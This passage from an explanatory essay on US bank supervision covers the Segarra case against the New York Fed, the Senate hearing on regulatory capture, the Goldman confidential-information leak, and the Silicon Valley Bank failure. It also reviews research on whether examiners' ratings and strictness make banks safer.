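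The judge held that SR 08-08 was neither a law nor a regulation. It described what banks "should" do but set no requirements, and the Federal Reserve had not put it out for public comment or published it in the Code of Federal Regulations. Segarra's complaint alleged that Goldman had broken more than 15 other legal provisions, but said that she lost her job over SR 08-08. The judge also found that the law did not protect Segarra's refusal to change her findings, because it covers providing information, not refusing to alter it. She expressly reached no conclusion about whether Goldman had followed the guidance, and she left Segarra free to bring her other claims in state court.

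The day before the oral argument, Judge Abrams told both sides that her husband, a partner in a law firm, was advising Goldman. Segarra's lawyer said twice that she would not ask the judge to step aside. A week after the argument, she asked for more details about the husband's work. The judge refused and wrote that the timing suggested an attempt to shop for another judge.

Segarra appealed and lost in September 2015. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed in *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y* (2015) that she could not sue the three officials personally, and called one of her arguments "frankly quite silly". In a shorter order issued with that decision, *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015), the court upheld the dismissal of her claim against the New York Fed itself.

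The courts never decided why the New York Fed dismissed her, but their reading of the statute affects other examiners. It protects an examiner who reports that a bank has broken a capital rule, but may not protect one who reports that a bank ignores risk-management guidance, unless the fault amounts to gross mismanagement or another wrong listed in the statute.

### The Senate hearing

On 26 September 2014, ProPublica published the story and *This American Life* broadcast it. Eight weeks later, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, held a hearing on capture.

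Dudley's main defence was that the banking system had become much safer since 2009, with more capital and better risk management. He objected that the public had heard about 10 minutes out of 46 hours, and that he could not judge whether those minutes were typical. Warren replied that 10 minutes of backing away from a bank would be a problem even if staff did their jobs the rest of the time. Dudley's objection is strong against any claim about the New York Fed's usual behaviour, but weaker against the account of the two episodes, since he confirmed much of what had happened and disputed what it meant.

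Warren called supervisors cops on the beat, but Dudley compared them to a fire warden, who checks that a building is well run and won't burn down. He thought supervisors should report any crime they see, but that hunting for crimes is not their main purpose. This view helps to explain the Santander decision, because a supervisor who held it would have no reason to interfere with a misleading transaction that didn't threaten anyone's solvency.

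The senators were also concerned about where supervisors worked before and where they go next. Dudley had spent 21 years at Goldman. Senator Jack Reed wanted to require Senate confirmation for the president of the New York Fed, since banks elect some of the directors who choose the president. Dudley pointed out that directors who represent banks have no vote on the appointment and that the Board of Governors in Washington must approve it.

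Dudley said that senior supervisors who left the New York Fed had to wait a year before taking pay from a firm they had supervised. More junior examiners could go straight to one, though colleagues would review their past work for bias. He agreed that this gap deserved another look. He doubted that "revolving door" was a fair description, because supervisory staff had stayed for more than nine years on average.

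Beim thought the one-year rule addressed the wrong problem. Few examiners join the bank they supervised, he said, but bankers and supervisors form one community, and an able official can expect an offer from some bank. Silva had gone to GE Capital, which he had not supervised. Beim wanted to bar supervisors from working for any bank for three years, so that they would have to decide which profession they belonged to. Michel answered that a long ban would create its own bad incentives. Agencies would have to pay far more to attract good people, who would have a comfortable job for life and little reason to work hard. Beim accepted part of this and suggested paying examiners for performance.

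They also disagreed about committees. Dudley said that a committee drawn from across the Federal Reserve now made the important decisions about the largest firms, with only 3 of its 16 members from New York, so that no captured individual or Reserve Bank could decide alone. Beim doubted that this would help much, because he wanted more independent thinkers, not more vetting. The two remedies conflict, because a committee that can overrule an examiner who has grown too fond of a bank can just as easily wear down one who has found something wrong.

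Some changes had come before the hearing. Dudley said that annual reviews now took account of whether examiners spoke up, and that teams spent more time at headquarters. Others followed the publicity. Brown said it was only after ProPublica began publishing its stories that Goldman stopped its investment bankers from holding shares in companies involved in deals they advised on. The Federal Reserve Board announced two reviews of whether senior officials were hearing about disagreements among their staff, one of them by its inspector general. Warren asked Dudley to invite Beim back to check what had become of his recommendations. Dudley said he would like to think about it. He had not spoken to Beim about the report since receiving it.

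### The leak to Goldman

The day before the hearing, *The New York Times* had reported that a Goldman employee who used to work at the New York Fed was getting confidential information from a former colleague there. The employee, Rohit Bansal, was a former bank examiner who worked at Goldman under Joseph Jiampietro, a managing director in the group that advised financial companies.

The Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021), by an administrative judge in the case against Jiampietro, concerns disclosures in August and September 2014, including CSI used in presentations to clients and information about a CAMELS rating. When it announced Goldman's fine, the Federal Reserve Board (2016) said that the firm's staff had used CSI to solicit business from clients and prospective clients. Goldman was selling advice to other banks, and knowing what examiners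 think of a bank helps an adviser.

| Date | Authority | Target | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | New York State | Goldman | $50 million |
| November 2015 | Federal Reserve | Bansal | Permanent ban from banking, after a guilty plea |
| August 2016 | Federal Reserve | Goldman | $36.3 million, and an order to improve its controls |
| April 2022 | Federal Reserve | Jiampietro | Permanent ban from banking, by agreement |

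New York State penalized Goldman for failing to supervise Bansal properly, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Goldman to Settle Federal Reserve Charges Over Leak of Central-Bank Secrets* (2016). The Federal Reserve also barred Goldman from re-employing anyone involved. It has since ended its enforcement action against the firm, Nicodemus reports in Compliance Week.

Jiampietro fought the case for almost six years. His lawyer called the allegations demonstrably false (Ingram, 2016, *Fed penalizes Goldman Sachs for use of confidential data*). Jiampietro argued, among other things, that the rule against using CSI covered only information that an agency had released through its official procedure, so a person who found an examination report in a coffee shop could use it freely. The judge rejected this argument. She found that the undisputed evidence showed misconduct, but that his culpability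 was still in dispute. Witnesses also gave conflicting evidence about the Federal Reserve's accusation that he had told Bansal to obtain CSI. The case ended before any hearing could settle these points, when Jiampietro accepted the ban that the Federal Reserve Board (2022) announced.

People often tell this story together with Segarra's, but it concerns a leak of confidential information, and nobody showed that the leak made an examiner more lenient toward Goldman. It does support Beim's description of a single community, in which a former examiner's old colleagues at the agency can be useful to a new employer. It also shows that a bank with contacts at the New York Fed could get information that the Fed kept from the public.

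### Deference and capture

The recordings contain more direct evidence of deference to superiors than of deference to Goldman. Silva deferred to the general counsel over Santander and to the lawyers over the conflicts policy, and he expected Segarra to defer to him. This obedience is not capture, but when junior staff don't contradict their seniors, a few senior people who favour the banks can bias the whole agency's work.

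There is little evidence of material capture. Silva's later job at GE Capital is consistent with it, but nothing suggests that he had the job in mind in 2012. Segarra had wanted to work at Goldman herself, and she was the hardest on the bank.

Cultural capture is a better explanation, but an imperfect one. After the Santander meeting, a Federal Reserve lawyer praised Goldman's thoroughness, and another colleague worried about seeming critical. But Silva had not come to share Goldman's outlook. He thought the Santander deal was shady, told his staff so, and then counted it a success that Goldman's executives had been nervous. Beim's point that acting on a problem is harder than noticing it describes his conduct better than any theory about sympathy for bankers.

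The case also falls short of Carpenter and Moss's proposed test. Segarra can argue that the New York Fed moved away from the public interest when it rejected her finding. But ProPublica does not report that anyone at Goldman asked for a softer finding or for her dismissal, so the case lacks proof of the industry's intent. It could still be a real case of capture, because a test this strict will miss some.

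The recordings also cannot show how common such episodes were. Segarra was already worried about her colleagues when she chose what to record, and journalists chose the excerpts. ProPublica approached four business-line specialists, but only one replied, and that person declined to comment. There are signs that her team was not unusual. Specialists at other banks complained at a meeting in January 2012 about who controlled their examinations, and Kim told Segarra that things were bad at JPMorgan too. Robert Hockett, a Cornell law professor who had worked at the New York Fed, told the Senate that he had seen no capture himself but had heard several stories much like hers. But these are complaints and second-hand reports, all from people on one side of an office dispute or their friends.

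Even a complete recording of one team could not show whether closeness to a bank makes examiners lenient. The examiners at Goldman might have behaved the same way towards a bank they visited once a year, or after two months in the building instead of two years. To test the effect of closeness, economists have had to compare the grades that many examiners gave to many banks.

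## Other explanations for weak supervision, and the charge that it is too strict

An examiner may go easy on a bank without sympathizing with it. Segarra's colleagues seemed at least as worried about their own superiors as about Goldman. Economists and former officials have proposed several causes of weak supervision other than closeness to bankers. Silicon Valley Bank is the best case for testing them, because the Federal Reserve both reviewed its own conduct and released its files. Bankers use the same case to argue that examiners demand too much.

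### Forbearance

During the 1980s many savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent the money as mortgages, became insolvent, and their supervisors let them stay open while the losses grew. The economist Edward Kane offered the most prominent explanation in *The S&L Insurance Mess* (1989). As Tarullo summarises it, closing an association would have looked like an admission that its supervisors had failed, so an official who wanted a well-paid job after leaving government was better off keeping it open and letting a successor close it.

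A hypothetical association has assets of 90 and owes its depositors 100, so closing it today costs the insurance fund 10 and embarrasses the official in charge. If the gap grows by a fifth each year, closing it in two years costs 14.4, but the official will have left by then and so has an incentive to wait. The delay also gives the owners time to gamble on a recovery at the fund's expense.

Kane's theory differs from material capture, though both involve job prospects. In Kane's theory, the official is hiding a failure from every future employer, so banning officials from joining banks they have supervised would not remove the incentive to hide it.

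Kane also thought that Congress had pressed supervisors not to close associations, and that supervisors had been slow to recognise some of the risks. At the Brookings event, Conti-Brown said that presidents sometimes want a bad bank to suffer, but much more often want it spared to avoid a crisis.

Tarullo treats forbearance as a starting point for explaining weak supervision. It explains the behavior of agency heads, who know when their terms end, better than that of examiners, many of whom expect to stay and none of whom could overrule a decision to delay. It also explains little about leniency towards a bank that still looks healthy. Since 1991 an inspector general has had to investigate every costly failure, which gives examiners who care about their reputation a reason to be strict.

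### Checklists, superiors and staff

Tarullo's own explanation is about careers inside the agency. Its leaders can't watch every examiner, so they set priorities, such as checking how banks manage a fast-growing type of loan. They add each new priority to the earlier ones, and the agency checks that examiners have covered them all, so in practice examiners work from a checklist.

When an examiner notices something odd that isn't on the list, investigating it takes time away from the listed items. If one of those goes wrong, superiors will blame the examiner for neglecting it. If the examiner asks superiors for permission to act on the oddity, they may refuse. Colleagues will then take the examiner less seriously, and so will the bank if it finds out. An examiner who sticks to the list avoids these risks and has an excuse if the oddity turns out to matter.

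Tarullo has asked many supervisors over the years whether fear of a bank failure outweighs their wish to please their leaders. They generally answered that a failure is unlikely and distant, while the consequences of displeasing their leaders are immediate. He calls the exercise "decidedly unscientific". If he is right, leaders who want strict supervision can weaken it by listing more risks, because examiners then have less time for a risk that nobody has thought of.

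Leaders who want looser supervision can carry out the "stealth deregulation" that Tarullo warns of in several ways. For example, they can require more proof before approving an enforcement action, or let staff know that certain subjects are unwelcome.

Politicians usually favour looser supervision until a crisis. In January 2006 the agencies proposed guidance on the risks of lending heavily against commercial property. Members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth, and a House subcommittee held a hearing on it that September. Within a few years more than 500 banks had failed, many with large losses on such loans. Presidents may also gain more influence over supervisors. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the law protecting members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. Tarullo expects the ruling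 to weaken the independence of the FDIC and the OCC, though perhaps not the Federal Reserve's.

A simpler explanation is that the largest banks have grown faster than the number of examiners and have become harder to examine. The five largest bank holding companies had combined assets of about $2.3 trillion in 1999 and $13.2 trillion in 2024, which is more than triple after inflation. The OCC's corps of examiners grew by about 27% over the same period. Examiners also need more skill to judge whether a bank has hedged its risks properly with derivatives than to check a loan file. Tarullo doubts that the average supervisor at a large bank can detect the risks that rules miss.

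### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and the venture capital firms that invested in them. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, as its customers raised large sums and deposited them there. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), an audit by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, found that over 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022. The industry figure was about 45%.

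The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds backed by the government. They carried almost no risk of default, but a bond that pays 2% loses value once new bonds pay 4%. The bank's securities had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would cut their value by roughly 6%. On the $125 billion of securities it held in 2021, that is nearly $8 billion, about half the $15.5 billion of equity it reported a year later. Short-term rates rose by more than four points in 2022. Because the bank had said it would hold most of the bonds until they matured, accounting rules kept losses on those bonds out of its reported capital. Tarullo cites a calculation that the bank's equity at market prices was about minus $3 billion at the end of 2022.

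The bank's own models had shown the danger, and managers responded by changing the models. One model compared the present value of what the bank owned with the present value of what it owed. When rates rise, long-term bonds lose value, but low-interest deposits that stay for years become more valuable to the bank and offset part of the loss. The model's results had breached the bank's limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022 managers assumed that depositors would stay longer, which lowered the model's estimate of the risk without changing anything the bank owned. They had also begun to remove hedges that would have protected the bank against higher rates.

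Another model estimated how much cash the bank would need in a crisis. At the end of August 2022 it showed a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. In October managers adopted milder assumptions that lowered the estimated need by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its April 2023 review, records that supervisors knew of the October change and planned to evaluate it the following year. Supervisors had also accepted the managers' description of the 30-day shortfall as merely "operational", although the shortfall apparently violated a binding rule.

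| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| March 2017 to May 2021 | Gave the bank a composite of 2, a 2 for Management and a 1 for Liquidity in five successive reports |
| February 2021 | Considered a 3 for Management and a memorandum of understanding over weak technology controls, but went ahead with neither |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity and postponed the annual ratings by six months to gather more evidence |
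| June 2022 | Surveillance staff in Washington named the bank's parent among the firms with the largest unrealised bond losses |
| August 2022 | Lowered the composite and Management to 3 and Liquidity to 2, and planned a new memorandum |
| November 2022 | Issued an MRA on interest-rate models and planned to lower Sensitivity to market risk from 2 to 3 |
| March 2023 | Were still drafting the memorandum when the bank failed |

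The Federal Reserve released the annual reports behind these grades in its *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials*. In the May 2021 report, examiners described managers as "reactive as opposed to proactive" in identifying some risks, yet kept the Management grade at 2. The reviewers thought the bank's strong profits had reassured the examiners.

On 8 March 2023 the bank's parent announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds, would book a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Withdrawals on 9 March, plus the $100 billion that managers expected to lose on 10 March, came to about 85% of all deposits. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of $16.1 billion.

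The firm then had 31 open findings on safety and soundness, about triple the number at similar firms, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review. In the full list, which the Federal Reserve also published, 15 concerned technology, data or outside vendors. Six concerned liquidity and one interest-rate risk, and even these seven dealt with plans, models and oversight. Judging by their titles, none required the bank to hold more cash or fewer long-term bonds.

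### Which explanations fit

Before 2021, the Federal Reserve supervised the bank as a regional one, and a lack of staff and skill explains much of the weak supervision in that period. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020 while the bank grew rapidly. One examiner would typically cover liquidity, interest-rate risk and the bond portfolio, and guidelines called for only a light review of areas that seemed low-risk. When specialists from across the Federal Reserve examined the bank's liquidity in late 2021, they soon found basic faults. But supervision was still slow in December 2022, even though the bank had a dedicated team of 15 by then and there had been repeated warnings from Washington.

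Tarullo's account fits those later delays best. Officials put off the downgrade in November 2021 partly because colleagues had rated the bank 2 only months earlier, and they wanted more evidence before reversing that rating. Staff dropped the memorandum on technology because they felt policymakers would not pursue it, which is the self-protective behaviour Tarullo describes. Staff at the Board in Washington rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022, which also supports his view that leaders struggle to judge examiners' work.

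However, surveillance staff had identified the risk of bond losses and named the firm in June 2022. In August, the firm's examiners still wrote that its large holdings of cash and government-backed bonds mitigated some of the risks of its growth. They seem to have misunderstood the danger, and fear of their superiors doesn't explain that.

The evidence that leaders quietly loosened supervision comes mostly from interviews. Staff repeatedly told the reviewers that they felt pressure after 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, though no formal policy required it. The blogger bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called these conclusions the most interesting in the review but also the most nebulous. Staff had an obvious reason to blame their superiors, and Michael Barr, who led the review, may have had a reason to blame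 his predecessor, Randal Quarles. KQED reports that Barr took over in July 2022, so the seven months officials spent drafting the last memorandum fell in his own term.

Some of the loosening was public. In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its stricter large-bank programme from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* objects that the Federal Reserve's review blamed the 2018 reforms instead of inflation and the Federal Reserve's own rate rises. The rate rises caused the bank's losses, but every bank faced higher rates, and examiners were supposed to check whether this one could withstand them.

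Forbearance is a poor explanation here, because it requires supervisors to know that a bank is in serious trouble. In August 2022 everyone involved in the rating agreed that the firm's safety did not appear threatened. Their reluctance to reverse a recent rating resembles the reputational motive Kane describes, but nobody seems to have been hiding a known insolvency.

Some facts are consistent with capture. Supervisors accepted the bank's word that its shortfall was "operational". When its chief risk officer left in April 2022, they decided not to cite a violation because the bank was looking for a replacement, though it did not find one until December. The new supervisory team was stricter than the old one, which would fit the idea that long contact softens examiners, but it was also larger and more experienced with big banks, and either difference could explain the strictness. However,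 supervisors had issued 54 findings since 2019, which doesn't suggest they were anxious to please the bank, and the delays arose mainly from officials consulting one another. The review found "no evidence of unethical behavior" by supervisors. That counts against favours and bribes, though the Federal Reserve was investigating itself, and cultural capture would not leave evidence of that kind.

These explanations call for different remedies. Some academics would pay examiners bonuses tied to the price of a bank's shares and bonds, which might counter any wish to avoid conflict. Tarullo objects that market prices can't reflect what investors don't know, that banks often fail after the examiner has moved on, and that nobody could fairly divide the blame for a case like Silicon Valley Bank. He sees some value in setting deadlines for decisions on examiners' requests to escalate a problem, a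 more modest idea similar to one from the Government Accountability Office. Examiners would still fear a refusal, but it would be clear who had refused.

### The charge of overreach

Bankers draw a different lesson from the 31 findings. Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute complained of "examination-as-management consulting" in testimony that the House Oversight Committee (2023) published. He argued that examiners already had considerable powers and needed to focus them on the core financial risks that destroyed the bank. Examiners had issued several findings about who could log in to the bank's computer systems while its bonds were visibly losing value.

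Bowman made a similar argument from inside the Federal Reserve. In a June 2025 speech that Tarullo cites, she called for less attention to "processes" and "documentation".

The argument holds even if examiners are sensible and well-meaning. Every finding requires a plan, meetings and proof that the problem has been fixed, which leaves managers less time to think about what could ruin the bank. Managers may also come to see satisfying the examiner as the goal. The Federal Reserve's review found that the board of Silicon Valley Bank's parent often treated supervisory findings as a compliance exercise.

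Bankers also object to how examiners make their demands. The public can comment on a proposed rule, but not on an examiner's private idea of best practice. The agencies confirmed in 2021 that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law, but a bank that ignores it risks an MRA and a lower Management grade, and can't complain about either in public. The bank may have to replace a procedure that works well with one that is just more familiar to its examiners.

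The Inspector General's audit partly supports the bankers. It found that supervisors of large banks tended to focus on risk management and its processes, and recommended guidance requiring them to assess financial indicators and future risks as well. But the failures in Silicon Valley Bank's processes mattered, because managers had altered two models in ways that made two of the bank's risks look smaller. The examiners' main difficulty in 2021 and 2022 was that they thought they lacked enough proof to act, which is evidence against the claim that their power is unchecked.

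### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the OCC and FDIC proposed a definition of "unsafe or unsound" practices, which Congress had left them to interpret. An imprudent practice would generally count as unsafe or unsound only if continuing it would be likely to materially harm the bank's financial condition. The proposal also covered MRAs. Sanneh reported that the two agencies finalised narrower supervision procedures in August 2026. The Federal Reserve did not join the proposal, but Bowman indicated that it had aligned its policies with the same standard.

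It is unclear whether this standard would have helped at Silicon Valley Bank. An examiner who started with financial risk might have worked out how rising rates would affect the bank's bonds. But to object in 2021, the examiner would have had to show that material harm was likely at a bank with record earnings and capital well above the minimum. Supervisors there already believed they needed more evidence than they had.

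The Federal Reserve's planned 30% cut in supervisory staff might do little harm if the remaining staff dropped enough unimportant work. But Tarullo notes that many experienced supervisors, who are best able to tell which work is unimportant, have left.

In April 2026 Randall Guynn and Julie Williams, of the Federal Reserve's supervision division, issued operating principles that require specific approval for any horizontal examination, which compares practices across banks. Tarullo thinks some limit is justified if examiners were using these comparisons to impose particular procedures on banks, but he thinks this requirement goes much further. There is evidence for both sides in the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. A horizontal review in early 2023 reached the preliminary conclusion that the bank's liquidity stress test was inadequate, and examiners had used materials from the same programme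 to find earlier faults at the bank. But supervisors had put off judging the bank's liquidity because they were waiting for that review.

In *The Hidden Risks of Simplifying US Bank Supervision*, the Stanford finance professor Amit Seru (2026) agrees with reformers that supervision imposes heavy fixed costs on small banks and that supervisors now have much better data than when the agencies designed CAMELS. But he warns against treating supervision as a mechanical exercise, citing his own research, in which examiners' judgements of management helped predict later falls in earnings and asset quality. He also objects to loosening capital requirements at the same time, because capital protects a bank when its supervisors misjudge it, and good supervision matters most when capital is thin.

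Tarullo thinks supervision can be both too strict and too lax, and that the checklist helps explain both. Examiners look closely at the items on the list and may issue an MRA over something minor to show their superiors they are paying attention. They have little time or encouragement to pursue anything else. If he is right, a shorter list would spare banks some pointless work, but examiners would still avoid raising concerns that their leaders might reject. The 2026 revision of CAMELS gives them another reason not to raise concerns about management.

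Outsiders also can't tell how much of the discarded work was pointless. Tarullo gives the example of checking banks' models for calculating possible losses, which supervisors could classify as either a matter of process or a financial risk. Silicon Valley Bank's assumption that depositors would stay longer was a fault in a process, and it concealed a financial risk large enough to wipe out the bank's equity.

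## What examiners learn, and whether it makes banks safer

Supervisors acted late at Silicon Valley Bank, but one failure can't show how well examiners usually do, because banks whose examiners catch problems in time rarely make the news. Confidential supervision is worth its drawbacks only if examiners regularly learn things that outsiders don't know and then act on them. Economists have tested whether examiners do both, using data on thousands of banks.

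### How much of a rating is new information

The Federal Reserve rates all but the largest bank holding companies from 1 to 5, a scale similar to the CAMELS scale for banks. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 25,245 of these confidential ratings, covering 2,593 companies from 2005 to 2023, with a formula. The basic version uses a company's size, equity, loans, securities, profits and previous rating, and explains about 72% of the variation in ratings. Beyhaghi and colleagues put the share at 70–80% overall and conclude that ratings are based mostly on observable facts.

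An outsider could not run this formula, because the last rating, by far its strongest predictor, is secret. If two companies have identical accounts but one got a 3 last time and the other a 2, the formula predicts new ratings about 0.7 of a grade apart. Part of the 72% therefore comes from ratings changing slowly, and public data alone would explain less. For listed companies, adding 23 more accounting ratios and five stock-market measures, all public, raised the share only from 68% to 71%.

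The unexplained part of a rating could reflect private information, the examiner's temperament or noise. Beyhaghi and colleagues measure it by rounding each prediction to the nearest whole grade and subtracting the result from the actual rating. The average gap, ignoring its direction, is 0.22 of a grade. Since every gap is a whole number, examiners must have given the predicted grade at least 78% of the time.

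### Distance, temperament and the business cycle

If examiners learn things on their visits, their ratings should differ more from the formula where they can learn more, and they do, slightly. Ratings were 0.033 of a grade closer to the formula when the examiners' office was more than 50 miles from the company than when it was within 25 miles. Ratings from off-site examinations were 0.027 closer. Ratings of listed companies, about which the market already knows a good deal, were 0.042 closer, and whether examiners visited these companies made little difference.

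Beyhaghi and colleagues found that distance still mattered when they adjusted for differences between examiners' offices, and when they looked only at companies that had changed examiners. The effect of off-site work disappeared in that smaller sample.

These effects are small. A difference of 0.033 amounts to one extra grade in about 30 examinations. The measure also counts any departure from the formula, whether an examiner is harsher after finding hidden losses or more lenient after getting to know the managers. The distance result is consistent with nearby examiners learning more, but it does not show that they are more accurate.

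An examiner's temperament has a clearer effect on a company's rating. Beyhaghi and colleagues measured temperament by looking at how each examiner had rated other companies. An examiner who had been a full grade tougher than the formula on those companies tended to be about a quarter of a grade tougher on the company in question. Tough examiners did not start with companies that had worse ratings, so the Federal Reserve was apparently not sending tough examiners to weak companies.

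Ratings also moved with the business cycle. They were most lenient during the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when they averaged 0.28 of a grade more lenient than the formula. In 2014, after Congress had tightened the law, they averaged 0.08 of a grade stricter. They were lenient again in the years before the failures of 2023. Beyhaghi and colleagues interpret this as supervisors relaxing in good times and tightening after bad ones. The leniency during the crisis fits that account less well, because the economy was already shrinking. The formula may have reflected collapsing profits sooner than annual examinations could.

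After a rating one grade worse than predicted, a company's assets were 5.9% smaller in the following year, and its equity was higher by 0.3% of assets. After a rating one grade better than predicted, bad loans were higher by 0.1% of assets, compared with an average of 1.3%. Adjusting for how tough each examiner usually was hardly changed these results, which Beyhaghi and colleagues take as a sign that companies were responding to the information in the ratings and not to the examiner's temperament. But a poor rating restricts a company's growth whether or not the company deserves it, so the fall in assets is only weak evidence that the ratings are right.

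Rimmy Tomy, who studied published enforcement orders with Anya Kleymenova, discussed the paper at a 2026 conference. She objected that the unexplained part of a rating also contains random error and the effect of anything the formula leaves out. Public facts and private information tend to be correlated, so a formula that omits the private information will misestimate the effect of the public facts. She suggested estimating everything in one step. The May 2026 version of the paper includes a check of this kind, in which the effect of distance shrinks by about a third but remains.

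### How well ratings anticipate failure

A more direct test is whether examiners give bad grades to the banks that later fail. Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner examine this in *Supervising Failing Banks*, using confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations of about 10,000 banks between 2000 and 2023. Around 550 of those banks failed. They report that 70% of the failed banks had a CAMELS rating of 5 in their last year, and only 7% had a 1 or 2. A bank with a 5 had a 30% chance of failing within the next three years, compared with 6% for a bank with a 4 and close to zero for a bank with a 1 or 2.

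They then compared the ratings with a formula based on published accounts, which uses a bank's income, reliance on expensive deposits and loan growth. Each score in the table below is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen bank that will fail in the period as riskier than a randomly chosen bank that won't. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

| Failure occurs | Ratings alone | Published accounts alone | Both together |
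|---|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| In two to three years | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| In four to five years | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Examiners' ratings predict bank failure slightly better than the accounts when failure is close, but worse when it is further off. Examiners seem to underestimate the danger of rapid lending growth in particular. Banks whose loans had grown fastest over three years were the most likely to fail in the next five, yet their ratings were only slightly worse than average. Between 2000 and 2007, while credit was booming, the share of banks rated 3 or worse stayed unusually low. In conference slides for *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner call ratings "reactive, rather than proactive". Still, adding ratings to the accounts improves forecasts of failure two to three years ahead, so examiners know something that isn't in the accounts.

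Tomy thinks predicting failure one year ahead is a low bar. The Altman Z-score, an old formula built from a few accounting ratios, predicts corporate bankruptcy a year ahead with 95% accuracy. She also suggests that supervisors may assign a rating of 5 only once everyone can see that the bank will fail, perhaps to protect their own reputation.

A rating of 5 is also partly a forecast of the supervisors' own next actions, because they decide when most banks close. Of 557 commercial banks that failed after 2000, all but 28 closed on a Friday, the day the FDIC prefers. Before federal deposit insurance, when depositors and owners usually forced the closure, failures were spread evenly over the week.

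### What examinations do to the accounts

The comparison in the table is a little unfair to examiners, because they help correct the accounts. A bank chooses how much to set aside for loans that may go bad, and when to write them off. Managers who want the bank to look healthy can delay both. An examiner who reads the loan files may tell them to record the loss, and the bank then has to revise a report it has already filed.

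*Supervising Failing Banks* finds that banks become much more likely to revise their reported income or equity in the month of an examination and just after it. Among banks within a year of failure, 30% revised their equity downwards in the quarter after an examination, and only 2–3% revised it upwards. The equity of a typical failing bank fell by about 9% of assets over its last five years, and revisions accounted for about 4 of those 9 points.

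Banks might have planned these revisions anyway and waited for the examiners to leave. To check this, Correia, Luck and Verner looked at banks whose examiners alternated between federal and state agencies on a fixed schedule. Revisions were more common after the federal examinations. The schedule had nothing to do with the banks' plans, so the examiners must have caused at least some of the revisions.

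Revisions also allow supervisors to act. When a bank's tangible equity falls below 2% of its assets, its supervisor refers it to the FDIC, which prepares to close it. Some banks first reported a ratio just above 2%, then one below 2% in revised accounts. Without the examination, they might have stayed open longer. The formula that outperforms ratings at long range might also do worse if nobody checked the accounts it relies on.

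### Stricter and more lenient examiners

The effect of supervision is hard to measure because supervisors spend the most time on the worst banks, so a simple comparison would make examiners look as if they caused failures. Correia, Luck and Verner addressed this problem by again using the alternating schedule, in which federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks with good ratings and less than $10 billion in assets. Earlier research by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues had found that federal examiners grade the same bank more harshly than state examiners do.

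When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 and the crisis deepened, some of these banks were due for a federal examination and others for a state one. Which examination came next was close to random, and the two groups had been nearly identical before the crisis, with average ratings of 1.58 and 1.57. The timing had lasting effects because overstretched supervisors spent the following years on the banks they had already marked as troubled.

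The table shows what happened to about 3,600 banks up to the end of 2013. The last column gives the estimated effect of having at least one federal examination in the 18 months after Lehman failed.

| Outcome | Average for all banks in the sample | Effect of a federal examination early in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rating of 3 or worse | 21% | 9.5 points higher |
| Chance of a public enforcement action | 18% | 5.7 points higher |
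| Chance of failure | 3.4% | 3.2 points higher |
| Time from Lehman to closure, if the bank failed | 962 days | 432 days shorter |
| Cost to the insurance fund, if the bank failed | 22% of assets | 9 points lower |
| Growth in lending | 14% | 5.8 points lower |

Banks under stricter examiners also paid out less to shareholders, by a total of 1.4% of their pre-crisis assets. Even so, they reported slightly less capital, presumably because they had recognized more of their losses. Among banks that still existed in 2018, the gap in lending had closed.

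The increase in failures is nearly as large as the average failure rate. Some banks closed because their turn for a federal examination came when it did, while similar banks under state examiners survived. Whether the extra closures were good depends on whether those banks were already insolvent, as with the failures that followed published orders.

A healthier bank costs less to close, so the lower cost to the insurance fund doesn't settle the question. Correia, Luck and Verner estimate that faster closure explains at most about a third of the saving. The cost figures also come from only 116 failures and are barely statistically significant. *Supervising Failing Banks* takes no position on whether supervisors closed too many banks or too few. Tomy adds that the experiment compares two kinds of supervision, so it shows that strictness has effects, but not that supervision as a whole works.

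### An office that moved

To test what supervision does, a researcher would remove it from some banks and not others. Something close to this happened in 1983, when the regional Federal Home Loan Bank that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. The official reason was better air travel, but Texas had wanted the office for decades and got it once Arkansas had lost influence in Congress.

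Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37, including the head, resigned rather than move. Most of those who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. Two field supervisors divided a territory of 550,000 square miles and almost 500 associations. Later in the decade, supervisors considered three associations each to be a normal limit. Oversight took about two years to return to normal.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, compared associations in this district with others that followed the same federal rules but kept their supervisors. The less supervised associations made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018), an earlier manuscript of the article, estimates that their risky property investments rose by about 7% of assets,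 enough that modest losses on them would have brought many associations close to insolvency. Associations in the district later failed more often, and insolvent ones stayed open longer, which made their failures more expensive for the insurance fund.

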